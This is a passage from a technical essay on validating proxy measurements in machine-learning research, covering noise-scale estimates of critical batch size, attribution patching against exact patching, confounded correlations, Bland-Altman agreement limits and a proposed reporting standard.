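Ordinary training can cause such a change. If the gradient starts at (0.1, 1), seven steps of noiseless gradient descent with a step size of 0.005 bring it to about (0.097, 0.008), because each step halves the steep component and barely changes the shallow one. The constant rises from 0.51 to about 31, although $H$ and $\Sigma$ haven't changed.

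McCandlish and colleagues knew that the assumption about $H$ was unrealistic. They reported that the two noise scales typically differ by only a small constant factor, particularly with training methods that make the curvature more even across directions. But they measured the exact noise scale on only one task, classifying photographs of house numbers with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where it predicted the critical batch size somewhat better than the simple noise scale did.

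They tested the simple noise scale much more widely, on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents. The critical batch size ranged from 20 to over 10 million (the largest value was only a lower bound), and the proxy usually predicted its order of magnitude. That is accurate enough to clearly distinguish a small image model from an agent that plays a complex video game. But a tenfold error matters to someone choosing the batch size for one model, and correlations across very different tasks provide little evidence about errors of that size.

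### Testing the noise scale on language models

The derivation assumes SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam, and with an optimiser based on K-FAC, than with SGD. The simple noise scale depends only on $G$ and $\Sigma$, which are the same for every optimiser at given parameters, so one value can correspond to several critical batch sizes.

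Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size of two OLMo language models directly. They continued training from checkpoints saved throughout the original run, trying several batch sizes for each checkpoint and raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They compared the losses after 2 billion tokens and defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

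In both the 1B and the 7B model, the measured critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale, used as a proxy for it, was too low by several orders of magnitude. The proxy's trend over training looked fairly similar to the measured trend in the 1B model but didn't clearly match it in the 7B model. Merrill and colleagues concluded that the proxy is unreliable and questioned whether any constant could validly convert it to the critical batch size. Checking the trend only on the 1B model would have made the proxy look more reliable than the 7B result justified.

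Their own measurement is weak late in training, when the loss falls slowly. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 each time the number of training tokens doubles. After 300 billion tokens, another 2 billion would lower it by only about 0.001. A copy that learned nothing from those 2 billion tokens would still be within the tolerance of 0.01, so the test would mainly detect batch sizes that make the loss rise.

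Their full training runs are better evidence that the noise scale was too low. They trained one 1B model with 1,024 documents per batch throughout and another with 4,096, on the same number of tokens. According to McCandlish and colleagues' theory, the data needed to reach a given loss is proportional to $1 + B/\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. If the critical batch size were 41 documents, a hundredth of the measured value, the second model would have needed almost four times as many tokens as the first to reach the same loss. The two models' final losses were nearly equal, at 2.5486 and 2.5506.

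### Results that favour the noise scale

Aach, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *OpenGNS* (November 2026). They recorded the simple noise scale in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators, ranging from 11 million to 1 billion parameters. In all three groups, it followed the general trend of the critical batch size as the loss fell. At a given training loss, it was also roughly the same across model widths. They used a parameterisation designed to keep good settings stable as width changes, so the result may not hold for models scaled in other ways.

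Because the noise scale is consistent across sizes, a developer could measure it on a small model and expect a similar value for a larger one at the same loss. The developer would still need to convert that value to a batch size, because the noise scale tended to be too low for language models and image generators and too high for the image classifier. The errors for language models were much smaller than the orders-of-magnitude errors that Merrill and colleagues reported.

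Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues defined it as the batch size at which reaching a given loss takes twice the minimum amount of data. Aach and colleagues allowed only 20% more data than with the smallest batch, which by the formula above gives a value about a fifth as large. A noise scale that perfectly predicted the original value would therefore look about five times too high. This could explain the result for the image classifier, where the gap largely closed when Aach and colleagues allowed 50% more data. It can't explain the results for language models and image generators, where the noise scale was too low even against the smaller value and would fall further short under the original definition.

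Merrill and colleagues' rule also differs, and Aach and colleagues consider it closer to the largest batch size that doesn't break training. A conversion constant fitted to one of these definitions shouldn't be expected to work for another, even on the same model.

The noise scale also depends on how well the learning rate is tuned. In one language model, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 at a fixed batch size changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. The critical batch size didn't change, because Aach and colleagues calculated it using the best learning rate for each batch size. The noise scales from well-tuned runs agreed closely, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. A developer should therefore take the measurement from a well-tuned run.

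Each task type has one dataset and one model family, so the split between classification and generation is only a plausible pattern. Earlier results partly support it. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale was too high for a handwritten-digit classifier and too low for two image generators, but about right for a small language model with an older architecture.

Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, treat the simple noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimator. They also fitted their own exponent for scaling the learning rate when the batch size increases during training. The loss curve stayed smoother when they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size to the power 0.53 instead of the usual 0.5, although for a doubled batch this makes the learning rate only 2.1% higher than the usual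 rule would. They present 0.53 as a recipe for their own models. There is reason for caution, because under the formula they cite, the best exponent should fall from 0.5 for small batches to 0.25 at the batch size where larger batches stop helping much.

### Attribution patching in two robot-control models

Attribution patching has failed more abruptly across setups than the noise scale, which kept some of its usefulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) studied two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, use the same general method to generate movements but bring in the instruction differently. In π0.5, the part that generates movements shares its attention layers with the language model, while GR00T has separate attention layers that take the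 language model's output as input.

Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in five ways, including substituting a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", and deleting the text. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's attention output affected the error in the predicted movement, then checked a subset of layers with activation patching. The table shows the correlations between the two methods' results.

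| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without swapped directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 is statistically significant. This could be due to a small sample, but the reported p-value of 0.49 implies about 62 measurements. If those were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, which rules out close agreement.

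Instructions with swapped directions produced the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates were dozens of times too small and had the wrong sign, which no positive multiplier could correct. Leaving out these instructions slightly improved the ranking but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so they were not the only problem.

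A researcher who had checked the method only on GR00T would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been badly misled about π0.5. The experiment doesn't show why the models differ. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that activations in π0.5 pass a threshold or saturate when directions change. They treat the link between the models' architectures and their sensitivity to language as a hypothesis, since the models differ in other ways too. Two models are also too few to tell which result is more typical.

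### Agreement from a shared cause

A proxy can also agree with its reference quantity across many models because something else moves both. Suppose a researcher trains three models at a low learning rate and three at a high one:

| Learning rate | Proxy | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 12, 10 |
| High | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 6, 4 |

A higher learning rate raises the proxy and lowers the curvature, which produces a correlation of −0.92 between them across all six models. Among models with the same learning rate, the correlation is exactly zero, so the proxy gives no information about curvature beyond what the learning rate provides.

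In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (September 2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Their proxy is the average squared activation of a network's hidden units, which takes only forward passes to compute. They chose it because a related quantity bounds the curvature of the loss in the last layer. But a model with a higher bound can still have lower curvature, so the bound doesn't determine how models rank by curvature.

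They trained sets of 48 small networks to predict properties of molecules, proteins and drugs, varying the learning rate, width, depth and two regularisation settings within each set. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the proxy and the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, before and after controlling for learning rate, width and depth.

| Prediction task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
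| Lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), shifted test data | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein variants) | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Caco2 (how easily a molecule crosses gut cells), random split | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Amylase (enzyme variants) | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| GDSC2 (drug response) | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The adjustment removed most of the association in the first two rows. Correlations within narrow ranges of learning rate agreed with the adjusted figures, so the result doesn't depend on the method of adjustment. On Amylase and GDSC2, however, the association became slightly stronger, with opposite signs. A shared cause therefore explains only some of the results, and the relation changes from task to task. The adjustment left out the two regularisation settings, which could also be shared causes.

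Such an association can predict curvature in new networks drawn from the same mixture of learning rates, but it will fail if the researcher keeps the learning rate fixed and changes the training data.

The same concern applies to the favourable noise-scale results. Both the noise scale and the critical batch size rise as the loss falls, so they will follow a similar trend over training even if they are otherwise unrelated. A harder test would compare setups at the same loss and check whether those with a higher noise scale also have a higher critical batch size. Within each of Aach and colleagues' tasks, neither quantity varied much with model size at a given loss, so there is little variation to test.

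### Comparing interventions

Medical researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe. Heart attack survivors with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large randomised trial then found that two of these drugs raised the death rate, even though they did suppress the beats. The association across patients hadn't shown that a treatment that improved the surrogate would also improve survival. To establish that, researchers have to compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome, across trials.

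A proxy that correlates with an outcome across models can still mislead a researcher who uses it to choose between interventions on one model. Suppose that across 50 models, an internal score correlates at 0.9 with the rate of harmful answers, and that one model has a score of 0.6 and a harmful rate of 30%. Removing some training data lowers the score to 0.4 and the harmful rate to 15%. Training the model to suppress the internal pattern behind the score lowers the score to 0.2 but leaves the harmful rate at 30%. A researcher who relied on the score would choose the second intervention, even though only the first reduced harmful answers.

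Nagarsekar and colleagues observed something close to this when they used their proxy to choose among trained networks. On most tasks, networks with a lower proxy tended to have a smaller gap between their loss on training data and their loss on new data. But a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a lower loss on new data, because that loss is the training loss plus the gap. A network with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.6 on new data, while one with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2 has a loss of 0.4.

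On Amylase, the network with the lowest proxy value had usually stopped working, with a median of 99.8% of its hidden units inactive and almost constant predictions. In all 20 repetitions, it had a lower squared error on new data than the network chosen by validation loss, because predicting the training average happened to do well on that task. But it was useless for ranking the enzyme variants. When Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half of their units inactive, the advantage in squared error was no longer statistically significant.

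A proxy meant for comparing interventions needs to be tested on several of them, by checking how closely its change matches the change in the reference quantity for each. Adding prompts makes the measurement of each change more precise, but with only two interventions, a proxy unrelated to the reference quantity still has an even chance of picking the better one.

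## What a validation should measure and report

A developer might use the same proxy to pick 20 attention heads for further tests, to claim that no other head matters, or to report how much a single head contributes. An error that is harmless for one of these uses can invalidate another, so a validation should start by specifying what decision the proxy will inform.

| Decision | Main statistic | Errors it detects |
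|---|---|---|
| Rank the items | Rank correlation, overall and near the cutoff | Items in the wrong order |
| Find all the large effects | Recall of the largest effects, with an upper limit on how many the shortlist misses | Important items with low proxy values |
| Estimate the size of an effect | Average residual and limits of agreement, separately for small and large effects | Estimates that are too large, too small or too scattered |
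| Compare models | Error in the difference between models | Errors that change from one model to the next |

### Correlation and agreement

Researchers often report a correlation and little else. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) explains why this misleads doctors who want to replace one instrument with another. Calipers that measure body fat pinch a fold of skin, so their readings are always twice the thickness of the fat but correlate perfectly with it. A proxy that always gives twice the exact effect would also correlate perfectly with it, but anyone who used its values would overstate every effect by 100%.

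Correlation also depends on how widely the sample varies. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation between the meters was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. The meters can't have agreed worse in both halves of the sample than in the whole, so the correlations were lower because each half covered a narrower range. The effects of model components usually vary widely, with many near zero and a few large, so a high correlation is easy to get.

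Bland and Altman recommend working with the differences between the two measurements. If the differences have mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, about 95% of them should lie between the limits of agreement

$$d - 2s \quad \text{and} \quad d + 2s$$

For the two meters, $d$ was −2.1 and $s$ was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. Despite the correlation of 0.94, the meters could differ by more than 75 litres a minute in either direction, which is too much for treating patients. Bland and Altman advise deciding on an acceptable difference before collecting the data. Their method is now standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the studies it covered used the method.

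For a proxy, the limits of agreement are the mean residual plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. They assume that the residuals are roughly normally distributed, which is often wrong for patching. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error. If 990 components have a residual of 0 and ten have a residual of 1, the limits are about −0.19 and 0.21, but the ten errors are almost five times the upper limit. A researcher should therefore also report percentiles and the largest errors found.

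The limits also work well only if errors are equally large for small and large effects. If the exact effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the proxy doubles them, the residuals run from −1 to −4, and a single pair of limits (−5.1 and 0.1) describes none of them well. Taking logarithms first solves this here, because every exact effect is then the same distance below its proxy value. But patching effects can be zero or negative, and these have no logarithm, so calculating the limits separately for several ranges of effect size is usually better.

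Grouping the items by exact effect shows whether the proxy is wrong on the important ones. Grouping them by proxy value shows how far to trust an estimate of, say, 0.5 on an unchecked item. A single correlation can hide where scores disagree. In an example from *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, one rater's scores are too high at the low end and too low at the high end compared with another's, but the Spearman correlation is 0.94.

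Something similar happens in language models. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well attribution patching ordered all the attention heads. Among the model and task combinations for which they describe this measure, factual recall in Gemma-2-2B had the highest value, 0.72. But the average error on the five most important heads for that task was 52% of the full range of exact effects.

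Noise in the exact measurement also limits agreement, because even a perfect proxy cannot match exact measurements that vary when repeated on the same item. Bland and Altman used each meter twice on every person. Judging by the variation between repeated readings, noise alone would give the differences between the meters a standard deviation of about 25, compared with the 38.8 they observed. Noise therefore explains about 42% of the variance in those differences, and more careful readings would not remove the rest. Influence researchers can separate noise from the remaining disagreement in the same way, by training several models on each subset of the data.

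### Recall and differences between models

Top-*k* recall is the share of the *k* largest exact effects that are also among the proxy's top *k*. Suppose the ten largest exact effects have proxy ranks 1 to 9 and 400. Top-ten recall is then 90%, which is good enough for someone who wants a few strong candidates, but someone who needs all ten would have to check the proxy's top 400.

Kramár and colleagues measure this by the number of forward passes needed to find the *K* largest effects. They count the passes used to compute the estimates, plus those used to patch components in order of the proxy until all *K* are found. In the example, finding nine of the ten takes nine patches after the estimates, and finding all ten takes 400. A component that the proxy wrongly ranks high adds one patch, but an important one that it ranks low can add hundreds.

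A smaller average error doesn't guarantee better recall. Zhang and colleagues' correction from earlier prompts greatly reduced the error in average effects on factual completion, but they could not establish that it improved recall of the ten largest effects. The correction would be useful for reporting effect sizes but might be useless for choosing ten components to study.

The accuracy of a comparison between models depends on whether the proxy's errors cancel. If the exact values for two models are 10 and 12, a proxy that gives 13 and 15 is off by 3 for both models but gets the difference right. A proxy that gives 11 for both is off by only 1 but shows no difference. As with interventions, the validation should test whether differences in the proxy match differences in the exact values, over many pairs of models.

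### How many exact checks are needed

Suppose a researcher decides what counts as a large error and then checks $n$ components at random. If a fraction $p$ of all the components have large errors, the chance that the sample contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 random checks find no large error, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the components have one. If there are 10,000 components, up to about 100 could still have large errors. The researcher would need about 2,600 checks with no large error to rule out ten or more such components at the same confidence, and 9,500 to rule out even one. If the 300 checks find one large error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find three, it rises to about 2.6%.

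A few hundred checks are also enough to estimate the limits of agreement. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as roughly $\sqrt{3s^2/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This is $0.42s$ for their 17 people and $0.10s$ for 300 checks. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45 litres a minute, so the study showed that the meters disagreed but left the size of the disagreement uncertain.

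These figures assume independent checks. Suppose the 300 checks cover 30 components on each of ten prompts. If the errors on one prompt tend to be alike, with a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{300}{1 + 29\rho}$$

independent checks. At $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 77, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.9%. If all the components on a prompt fail together, the 300 checks are worth ten, and the limit is 26%. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole groups of prompts when they calculate confidence intervals. A report that gives only the total number of checks leaves readers unable to judge how much they are worth.

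The same arithmetic applies to setups, where the sample size is the number of models tested, however many checks are run on each. If a proxy works on five models chosen at random, it could still fail on up to 45% of the models in that population. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 randomly chosen models without a failure, and researchers rarely choose models at random.

### Why low-scoring items need checks

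Researchers tend to run exact checks on the items with the highest proxy values. Suppose a researcher patches the top 100 of 10,000 components and finds that 80 have large effects. The shortlist's precision is 80%, but the researcher doesn't yet know how many large effects it missed. The researcher then checks 300 of the other 9,900 at random and finds no large effects. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the 9,900, or 99 components, could still have large effects. If 99 do, the shortlist contains only 80 of the 179 large effects, a recall of 45%.

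Sampling by stratum uses the checks more efficiently. The researcher divides the components into groups by proxy value, samples each group at random, and weights each group's result by the group's size. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 remaining components have middling proxy values and 9,000 have low ones, and the researcher checks 300 from each group. Six of the middling components checked have large effects, and none of the low ones do. The researcher therefore estimates that the shortlist missed 18 components, which is 2% of 900. Pooling the checks without weighting would give a rate of 6 in 600, or 1%, and an estimate of 99 missed components out of 9,900. That estimate is far too high because middling components make up half the sample but only about 9% of the population.

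Most of the remaining uncertainty is also in the low-scoring group, because it is so large. If 300 checks find no large effect, up to about 90 of the group's 9,000 components could still have one. Another 1,200 checks with the same result would lower this limit to fewer than 20. Patching random subsets of components together, as Kramár and colleagues do, can set such a limit with less computation if the effects are roughly additive.

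### Tests with known answers

Even exact measurements can be misleading, so it helps to test methods on systems where researchers know the right answer. Researchers can use deep linear networks to test methods for estimating the local learning coefficient, and models built around a known algorithm to test methods for finding circuits.

Tracr does this directly by compiling short programs into transformers. But most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, so a method might behave quite differently on it than on an ordinary model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic small transformers, each with a planted circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of the new model. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value from another input, and penalised the model if its output differed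 from what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main 16 models until both kinds of replacement gave the right output every time on validation data.

Attribution patching on edges found the planted circuits poorly in these 16 models. A version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, which tests edges by patching them. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. But they also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. A gradient-based proxy could fail because of these small gradients and still work on an ordinary model, which weakens their argument.

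The known answer also depends on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from another input, some components outside the planted circuit also affected the output. A method that uses zero as its baseline could therefore find real effects outside the circuit, and the benchmark would count them as mistakes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary language models. Its four tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Part of the test data is private, and the private IOI data contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The benchmark also includes randomly chosen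 circuits as a useful check. One method scores edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input. On IOI with Llama-3.1-8B, its circuits matched the model's behaviour less closely than random circuits did (0.83 against 0.74, where 0 is best).

The benchmark includes one model with a planted IOI circuit. For this model, Mueller and colleagues report the chance that a random edge inside the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it.

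| Method of scoring edges | Score on the planted circuit |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance, while its approximations did well. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of changing one edge may not predict the effect of changing several together. Too few examples should move the score towards 0.5, not far below it, so interactions between edges seem the more likely cause, unless the edges were ordered incorrectly. The result comes from a single small model. But on IOI in GPT-2, exact patching gave the best circuits of any method.

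A proxy that reproduced exact patching's results perfectly would also have scored 0.28 on the planted circuit. Recovering a known circuit therefore tests whether a method finds circuits, not whether it matches the measurement it replaces. A researcher who wants to replace activation patching with attribution patching still has to compare the two directly.

These benchmarks also leave many uses of proxies untested. Planted-circuit models are tiny, and each performs one algorithm. The ordinary models in MIB have at most eight billion parameters and answer short questions with a clear right answer, a very different setting from a long conversation in which an assistant behaves badly. Neither benchmark covers influence scores or loss curvature. They are most useful for comparing methods of finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used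 MIB for this, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

A validation can also use a case where the known answer is that there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the false positives expected by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test in which researchers run their whole analysis on a network with random parameters. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier could use the activations of an untrained language model to partly predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

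This test can expose a false explanation, but it is little help in judging a proxy's accuracy. Patching a component of a random network changes the output, so an accurate proxy should show effects there too.

### A proposed standard

No established standard covers proxies with fitted constants. The following list is a proposal, with a reason for each item.

1. **Name the reference quantity, the target effect and the largest acceptable error before looking at results.** Influence scores can closely match one reference quantity but not another, so "accurate" means little until a researcher has said what the proxy should match.
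2. **Fit constants on some setups and test them on others.** New prompts for the same model and task can show that a constant isn't fitted to noise, but not that it works on another model or task.
3. **Vary one factor at a time.** If several factors change together, as with the two robot-control models, a failure doesn't show which one to watch for. Holding the other factors fixed also guards against associations that come from a shared cause. A final test should change several factors at once, because two changes that are harmless separately may not be harmless together.
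4. **Compare the proxy with a trivial baseline at the same cost.** Suitable baselines include random selection, keyword search and the exact checks on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that using their calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave about 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct attribution patching, so the proxy was clearly contributing something.
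5. **Report the uncertainty, and the number of independent prompts, seeds and models behind it.** A total of 300 checks can mean an upper limit of 1% or of 26%.
6. **Report the full cost, including fitting and exact checks.** Some corrections repay their cost only in long analyses.
7. **Report the failures.** An average over all tasks would hide the cases in which Guided-AP's correction made the estimates worse.
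8. **State the tested range.** This includes the models, tasks, training stages, baselines and sizes of effect. Without it, users can't tell when they have left the range.
9. **Recheck after a change of model or method.** A new model can break the relation between proxy and reference quantity without any visible change in the proxy. Sixty random checks without a large error are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%, if they are independent.

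Published guidance already covers much of what a validation should measure and report. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution methods that includes reporting the model and output under study, the baseline, the computation used for the approximation, the random seeds, the uncertainty and known failure modes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, adds that researchers should say which sources of uncertainty they left out. *Position* (2026), a paper about interpreting models of genomes, recommends setting numerical criteria before looking at any explanations, reporting results for all test samples instead of a few successes, and measuring improvement over random perturbation.

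*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says researchers should publish their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code, and track model versions. It also says they should use negative controls and show that a method recovers known mechanisms before applying it to models whose mechanisms are unknown. This last requirement may be too strict. InterpBench's results suggest it could exclude attribution patching, which recovers circuits in ordinary models quite well. A method's failure on a planted circuit is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a reason to exclude it.

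The published guidance gives less support for testing constants on separate setups, varying one factor at a time and rechecking after a change. The private test data in MIB, for example, are new examples of the same tasks on the same models. Kramár and colleagues come closer to supporting these practices when they advise "looking before you leap" in settings unlike those they tested. The main support for all three comes from experiments in which a proxy or a fitted constant worked on one setup and failed on another. Most of the published guidance also consists of proposals, and there is little evidence yet on how much following it improves results.

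### Objections

Exact checks are usually feasible even on the largest models if they cover only a sample of edges. Patching 300 random edges on one prompt takes about 300 forward passes, however many edges the model has, and a developer who can run a model for its users can usually run those too. Mueller and colleagues patched every edge, which took so long that they did it on only two of their four models, the larger of which has half a billion parameters.

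The objection is much stronger for influence scores, since nobody can retrain a frontier model hundreds of times. Vary and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings, but not enough to make this practical. A developer can still test the scores on smaller models, or repeat only a late stage of training, as researchers at Goodfire did with OLMo 2 7B. The developer should then adjust the claim to match the test. Retraining billion-parameter models can support the claim that the scores predict the results of retraining at that size. A developer who claims the same for a model a thousand times larger is extrapolating and should say so.

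The reference quantity may also be wrong, as the result for exact patching on the planted circuit suggests. Bland and Altman distinguish calibration, which compares an instrument with known values, from comparing two instruments when neither is certainly correct. Most validations of proxies are of the second kind, so agreement supports only the claim that the proxy can replace the reference quantity. A claim about behaviour needs a test of that behaviour, such as suppressing the chosen components and measuring how often the model still gives harmful answers. One such test with a random control group may be more useful than thousands of comparisons with a doubtful reference.

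A proxy used only to suggest hypotheses can reasonably be validated less strictly. Kramár and colleagues say that researchers can skip the test for missed components if missing some isn't a major concern, and that in certain cases they can also skip exact patching if false alarms don't matter either. In the OpenAI study of misaligned answers, the researchers used the proxy only to choose which latents to test by steering, so a poor proxy would have wasted some of those tests without making their results wrong. To claim that no other latent contributed to the misbehaviour, they would have needed to check a random sample of the latents they hadn't selected.
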